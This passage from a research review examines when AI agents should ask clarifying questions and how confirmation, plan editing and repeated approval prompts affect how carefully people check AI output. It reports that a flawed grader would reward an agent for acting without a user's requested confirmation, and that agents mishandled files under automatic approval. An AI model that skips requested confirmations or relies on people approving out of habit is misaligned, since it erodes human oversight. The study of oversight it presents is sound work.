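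The simulated user seems to have caused much of this harm. In the five tasks that failed after a forced question, it replied with a requirement that wasn't in the instructions, such as a year for which the website had no data. The agent followed the reply and never completed the action. In the main experiment, 78% of the simulated user's answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it. Unlike the perfect simulated users in many studies, this one can make asking look worse than it is. Real people would probably also invent answers sometimes when asked about something they had no view on, but it isn't clear how often.

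More questions wouldn't have solved most of the agents' problems. When an agent scored lower on a user's version of a request than on the original, the main cause in 59.9% of cases was that the agent tried but failed to meet a requirement the user had stated. In terms of the error model, *a* was low. Even when an agent asked about a requirement the user had left out of an information task, it went on to meet it in only 10 of 33 cases.

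### When the user has already said when to ask

Sometimes the user tells the agent when to check, so the agent doesn't have to judge whether a question is worthwhile. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) presents 516 tasks in simulated versions of everyday apps such as Amazon and Spotify, and 102 of them include this kind of instruction. In one, the user's brother has sent money for some shopping but often forgets to mention items, so the agent has been told to check with the user if the money doesn't match the total price. When it does, the user finds out that the brother also wanted a shredder.

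With the better of two agent designs, the six models that Chen and colleagues tested completed between 48% and 68% of these tasks and asked all the necessary questions. Qwen 3.7 Max did best, at 67.7%, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 60.8% and GPT-5.5 58.8%. The models did worse when they had to notice for themselves that the request was ambiguous, and the best score on those tasks was 50.0%.

An agent can fail a confirmation task by not asking the user or by making a mistake in the app, but missed questions seem to be a large part of the problem. Across the whole benchmark, agents asked all the expected questions on the tasks they completed successfully and only 37% to 40% of them on the tasks they failed.

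Chen and colleagues tested this more directly with GPT-5.5. It completed 41.8% of the tasks when it had to ask a simulated user for the missing information, 78.1% when it received the user's answers in advance, and 12.8% when the user refused to tell it anything. Most of the failures when it had to ask therefore came from not getting or not using information that the user would have provided. The agent still failed about a fifth of the tasks when it had all the answers.

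This simulated user was much more reliable than the one in *PersonaCUABench*. It could give only prepared answers, and when a question went beyond them, it told the agent to decide for itself. Chen and colleagues found 4 errors in 312 of its replies. They also designed the tasks so that an agent needs the prepared answers to succeed. The contrast between the two benchmarks suggests the value of asking depends on whether the person has the missing information and can give it accurately. *AppWorld-UL* shows how much agents lose by not asking when the person can provide that information.

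### Training models to ask at the right time

Su and Cardie argue that models rarely ask because developers train them to give answers that people rate as helpful. They propose rewarding models for showing uncertainty and asking questions, but don't test this proposal.

Jian and colleagues' experiment with questions about pictures, described earlier, provides better-controlled evidence that training can help. Their larger trained model asked for clarification on more of the ambiguous questions than GPT-4o did and fewer of the clear ones, so it was better at telling the two apart. Their control showed that most of the model's gain came from the exchange with the simulated user.

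The model's score on ambiguous questions rose by 6.3 points on average, but it asked for clarification on only slightly more than half of them, so each clarifying question added roughly 12 points. Whether that justifies interrupting someone depends on the task. Jian and colleagues trained the model to ask whenever a question was ambiguous, regardless of how much the answer mattered, so it didn't learn to weigh the benefit of asking against the interruption.

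A developer could build that trade-off into the training. Suppose the model earns one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and loses 0.1 points for each question it asks. It then scores highest by asking only when the reply would, on average, raise its chance of being right by more than ten percentage points, which is Horvitz's rule in another form. The penalty for asking could be larger for a user's casual question and smaller for a bank transfer.

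The result of such training would also depend on who answers the model's questions. A model that practises with a simulated user who is always right will learn to expect too much from a reply and will ask real people too often. If the simulated user invents details, the model may learn not to ask at all.

Scoring must give credit for stopping when stopping is right. In *PersonaCUABench*, one user asked to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer. The agent drafted the offer and stopped, but the automatic checker counted this as a failure because the agent hadn't sent anything. Stops that the user had requested accounted for 11.2% of the cases in which agents scored lower than on the original request. A model trained to maximise that score would learn to send the offer without waiting for confirmation.

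## Do people who have confirmed an interpretation check the answer less?

A person can confirm the system's interpretation and still get a wrong answer. Suppose the sales manager corrects the year and the treatment of refunds, but the system then counts some orders twice. If the exchange made her feel that the system understood her, she may forward the list of customers without looking at it closely. She might have checked it more carefully if the system had never asked her anything.

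This worry combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- *An exchange about meaning makes people feel understood.* Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to have the exchange or not, then asking how well the system understood them.
- *Feeling understood makes people check less.* This takes a measure of checking, such as reading time. It also takes some way to change the feeling without changing the answer, because people have less reason to question an answer that suits them better.
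- *Mistakes made after the exchange therefore get through.* Testing this requires answers with known mistakes. It also requires correct answers, because someone who accepts more of everything isn't necessarily a worse judge.

### An experiment with clarifying questions

Zheng and colleagues tested much of this in the November 2026 experiment mentioned earlier. Each of the 180 participants asked a chat assistant for help with three everyday decisions, and half of them answered two clarifying questions before getting help with each one.

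Each decision had three parts, and each part paired a fixed requirement with a preference the person had not yet stated. In the smart-lock scenario, for example, one part paired the one-week deadline with the choice of who would install the lock. The assistant asked about two of the three parts, then gave a recommendation of about 200 words, which the software assembled from prepared paragraphs.

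Each person saw one correct recommendation and two that each broke a requirement. For example, someone who wanted to install the lock herself might get one she could install but that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements were on the screen next to the chat, so she could find the mistake by comparing them with the recommendation.

People who had answered questions rated the assistant's understanding of their requirements and preferences at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9 in the other group (p = 0.020). They were also more satisfied (5.3 against 4.9) and felt less need to double-check (5.1 against 5.7). Trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups.

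They also spent less time reading each recommendation, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81 in the other group (d = −0.54, a medium-sized effect), and took 60 seconds instead of 81 to record their verdict (d = −0.42). Reading times were shorter for correct recommendations too, so the gap didn't arise only because the other group spent longer on mistakes.

People who had answered questions accepted 60% of recommendations unchanged, compared with 46% in the other group (d = 0.38, p = 0.024). They accepted more of both the correct recommendations (76% against 61%) and the wrong ones (52% against 39%). The questions seem to have made people readier to accept recommendations, whether correct or not, without much changing how well they distinguished the two. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the assistant had matched their preferences, whereas the other group got options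 the software picked at random.

The results for wrong recommendations depended on where the mistake was.

| Response to a wrong recommendation | No questions | Mistake in a part the questions covered | Mistake in the part they did not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole recommendation | 39% | 60% | 43% |
| Left the faulty paragraph unchanged | 57% | 72% | 59% |
| Named the mistake in a written request | 38% | 23% | 37% |
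| Later said they had noticed it | 50% | 37% | 43% |

Among people who answered questions, the location of the mistake significantly affected every measure except whether they later said they had noticed it. The effect was small (d = 0.24 for leaving the faulty paragraph unchanged).

People who had answered questions missed more mistakes only in the parts they had discussed. In the part the assistant hadn't asked about, they named mistakes almost as often as people who had answered no questions, even though they read for roughly a quarter to a third less time. These figures suggest that faster reading was not the main problem. People may instead have treated a topic as settled once they had answered a question about it, even though their answer concerned a preference and the mistake concerned a deadline.

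Zheng and colleagues point out that the paragraphs on those parts always followed the person's stated choice, and people may only glance approvingly at a paragraph that gives them what they asked for. The experiment can't separate this explanation from the effect of feeling understood, so it supports the first claim better than the second. It only partly supports the third. Across all wrong recommendations, people who had answered questions named the mistake less often (30% against 38%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

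The result is only indirect evidence about confirmation, because the questions asked for preferences and never stated the assistant's interpretation. Explicit confirmation might do less harm than such questions. If the assistant had said "You'll install it yourself, within a week", the person would have had the deadline fresh in her mind when she read about a two-week delivery. But seeing the assistant repeat the deadline correctly might also have convinced her that its answer would meet the deadline.

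### When people can edit the plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied something closer to confirmation. Its 248 participants used an agent based on GPT-3.5 for six simulated tasks: making two currency trades, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent began each task with a written plan, which was flawed for the first three tasks and correct for the others.

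The researchers divided people into four groups of 60 to 64. One group could edit the plan, another could approve or change each action as the agent carried it out, a third could do both, and the fourth could do neither.

Editing made the plans slightly worse on average. Plans that people could edit scored 3.6 to 3.7 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the agent's own plans. Editing did help with the currency trades, where the agent had put both trades into one step and would have made only one of them. Even then, only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit the plan got the right final result, compared with none in the other groups.

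The reported totals imply that people spoiled at least 27 of the 363 correct plans they could edit, a false correction rate of at least 7%. If they repaired about 12% of flawed plans, as the currency results suggest, the break-even point would be about 0.6, so letting people edit would make plans worse overall unless the agent got more than about 40% of them wrong.

| What people could do | Tasks with the right final result |
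|---|---|
| Neither edit the plan nor control the actions | 54% |
| Edit the plan only | 47% |
| Control the actions only | 53% |
| Both | 56% |

These overall differences were not statistically significant, but editing significantly lowered accuracy on the alarm task, where the original plan was correct. Control over the actions helped most with the trip to Japan, because the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. People who could step in got this task right 22% to 23% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for the others.

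He and colleagues also asked people whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result. When the original plan was correct, 75% to 97% of people in each group judged the plan correctly. When the original was flawed, only 3% to 27% did, mostly because people trusted plans that were wrong. The researchers suggest that the plans' clear structure made them convincing. One participant said they mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

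However, people who could edit the plan didn't become less critical of the outcome. In every group, people were accurate about 65% of the time when judging whether the result was correct. Those who could edit the plan were also less confident in it than people who had no control. Similarly, the skin specialists agreed with a concept model's original diagnosis less often when they adjusted its features than when they left them alone.

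The difference from Zheng and colleagues' results might come from the type of exchange. Editing a plan was demanding and exposed people to the agent's reasoning, while answering two easy questions mainly showed them that the assistant was paying attention. If so, a confirmation that requires some thought may be safer than one that is merely pleasant. But He and colleagues measured trust with a yes-or-no question, which could miss a modest change in how carefully people checked.

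### Approving out of habit

Checking can also weaken through repetition. Most of the evidence comes from people approving actions or reviewing code, not confirming interpretations.

In Anthropic's study, paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and they caught fewer after seeing more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been faster, less careful workers from the start.

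In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 programmers through 11,429 reviews of code changes written by AI agents, over about seven months. Approval rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the latest, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over a similar period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

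Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved. They consider the drop in comments stronger evidence of habit, but better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. Without an independent measure of the code's quality, the study can't show how much of the extra approval was a mistake.

Smaller studies suggest why people stop reading. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users of AI agents said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

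*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may keep approving because they are tired or under pressure to deliver, and not necessarily because they trust the system more. If a system treats every approval as a sign of trust and asks less often, it could remove checks that people still want.

### Do any remedies work?

One remedy is to have people commit to their own interpretation before they see the system's. The manager could say which year she means, and the system could then point out any difference from its own interpretation.

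*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which 27 people answered questions before seeing an AI's answer. When the two answers differed, people switched to the AI's 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. This is some evidence that a firm view makes people harder to sway, but the researchers didn't assign confidence at random, and a confident person can be wrong.

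Withholding the AI's answer can also make people less accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared people who saw a model's two best answers with people who worked through smaller subtasks without seeing any answers. When the model was right, the people who worked through subtasks were 25.1 percentage points less accurate. When it was wrong, the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

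Another approach changes what the system asks, so that people can't respond automatically. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a finished draft. Three of the plans contained errors that carried over into the drafts. Some people had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step failed or changed, some did both, and some just pressed "Proceed".

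People who identified assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and those who considered "what if" questions accepted it most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from people who just pressed "Proceed". But in a second analysis, which adjusted for the task and for individual differences, identifying assumptions more than halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with pressing "Proceed" (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002).

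Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumption questions reduced over-reliance, but the conflicting analyses make that doubtful. The questions didn't significantly increase overall workload. People found the two kinds of question most helpful together, although the combination had no clear effect on their judgement. No group received prompts that varied from task to task, so the experiment doesn't show whether variety would slow habituation.

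More intensive prompting may help people check answers. KAIST's *LLM-box vs Thinking-box* (2026) describes a tool that prompts people to check an AI's answer sentence by sentence. In a study with 16 people, the tool helped them filter out false claims, but checking took longer and required more mental effort than with a tool that gave an automatic verdict.

A system could also mark what the confirmation did not cover. Zheng and colleagues suggest showing which requirements the system has checked and which conclusions rest on assumptions. For the smart lock, the system might display "You chose to install it yourself. I have not checked the delivery date." They warn that simply labelling a topic "covered" could make people even less likely to examine it. They did not test either design.

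Tests of similar markings have not been encouraging. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some people saw the model's uncertainty about each word, some saw it for each step of its reasoning, some saw it for the whole answer, and some didn't see it at all.

| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the model | Clicked a link to check | Final answers correct |
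|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 55.7% | 65.7% |
| For each word | 73.0% | No significant change | 64.8% |
| For each reasoning step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 64.6% |
| For the whole answer | 65.7% | No significant change | 61.7% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Marking individual words made people agree with the model more often, and marking steps made them check outside sources less. People may have relied on the uncertainty scores instead of checking.

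*PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that links each claim in an answer to its evidence. The display modestly lowered people's trust in the model (d = 0.44) but didn't significantly change how much they relied on it. A warning can therefore make people say they are more cautious without changing what they do.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. However, people who saw either were less likely to ask a follow-up question. A recap of the confirmed interpretation could work like an explanation and make a wrong answer more convincing, so it may be safer to link each requirement to the evidence that the answer meets it.

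### Can better answers make up for weaker checking?

Someone might reply that weaker checking doesn't matter if confirmation leaves fewer mistakes to catch. Whether this is true depends on the size of each effect. Let *E*₀ be the share of single-pass answers that are wrong and *m*₀ the share of those wrong answers that people accept. Let *E*₁ and *m*₁ be the same quantities with confirmation. Fewer wrong answers get through if

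*E*₁*m*₁ < *E*₀*m*₀.

In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 39% of wrong recommendations that came without questions and 52% of those that came with them. If confirmation had the same effect, it would have to reduce the number of wrong answers by a quarter to keep people from accepting more of them overall. The table below combines these rates with the invented example used earlier for the error model.

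| Chance that the interpretation is right (*q*) | Wrong answers accepted without confirmation | With confirmation, if checking stays the same | With confirmation, if checking weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.6% | 5.9% | 7.9% |
| 0.90 | 5.3% | 4.3% | 5.7% |
| 0.96 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 4.4% |

Confirmation still helps a system that misunderstands one request in five, but weaker checking of the answer erases most of the gain. If the system misunderstands only one in ten, confirmation does slight harm. The case for confirmation is therefore stronger for systems that often misunderstand people than for the best models.

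The result is more favourable when measured by how often people left the faulty paragraph unchanged, which was 57% of cases without questions and 66% with them. By that measure, confirmation needs to reduce wrong answers by only about 14%, which it does when *q* is 0.90. These calculations also assume that the mistakes left after confirmation are as easy to spot as the ones it prevents, which may not be true.

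Zheng and colleagues couldn't measure the overall effect because they planted the same number of violations in both groups. A study could measure it by having a real system produce its own answers, with and without confirmation, and recording how many were wrong before anyone checked them. It would then count how often people followed correct answers, followed wrong ones, overrode correct ones, and overrode wrong ones, which are the four outcomes that *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) defines for AI advice.

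The researchers could test whether the exchange itself weakens checking by showing the confirmed answers to a second group who had not taken part in it. Both groups would need the same written requirements, so that the answers suited them equally well. If the people who had confirmed the interpretation accepted more of the wrong answers, the exchange would be the likely cause.

Such a study would need about 230 wrong answers in each group to detect a difference between 39% and 52% with the usual 80% power. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, that means about 2,300 answers per group, and more if each person judges several. Planting extra mistakes would reduce that number, but people who noticed how common the mistakes were might check more carefully than they would in ordinary use.
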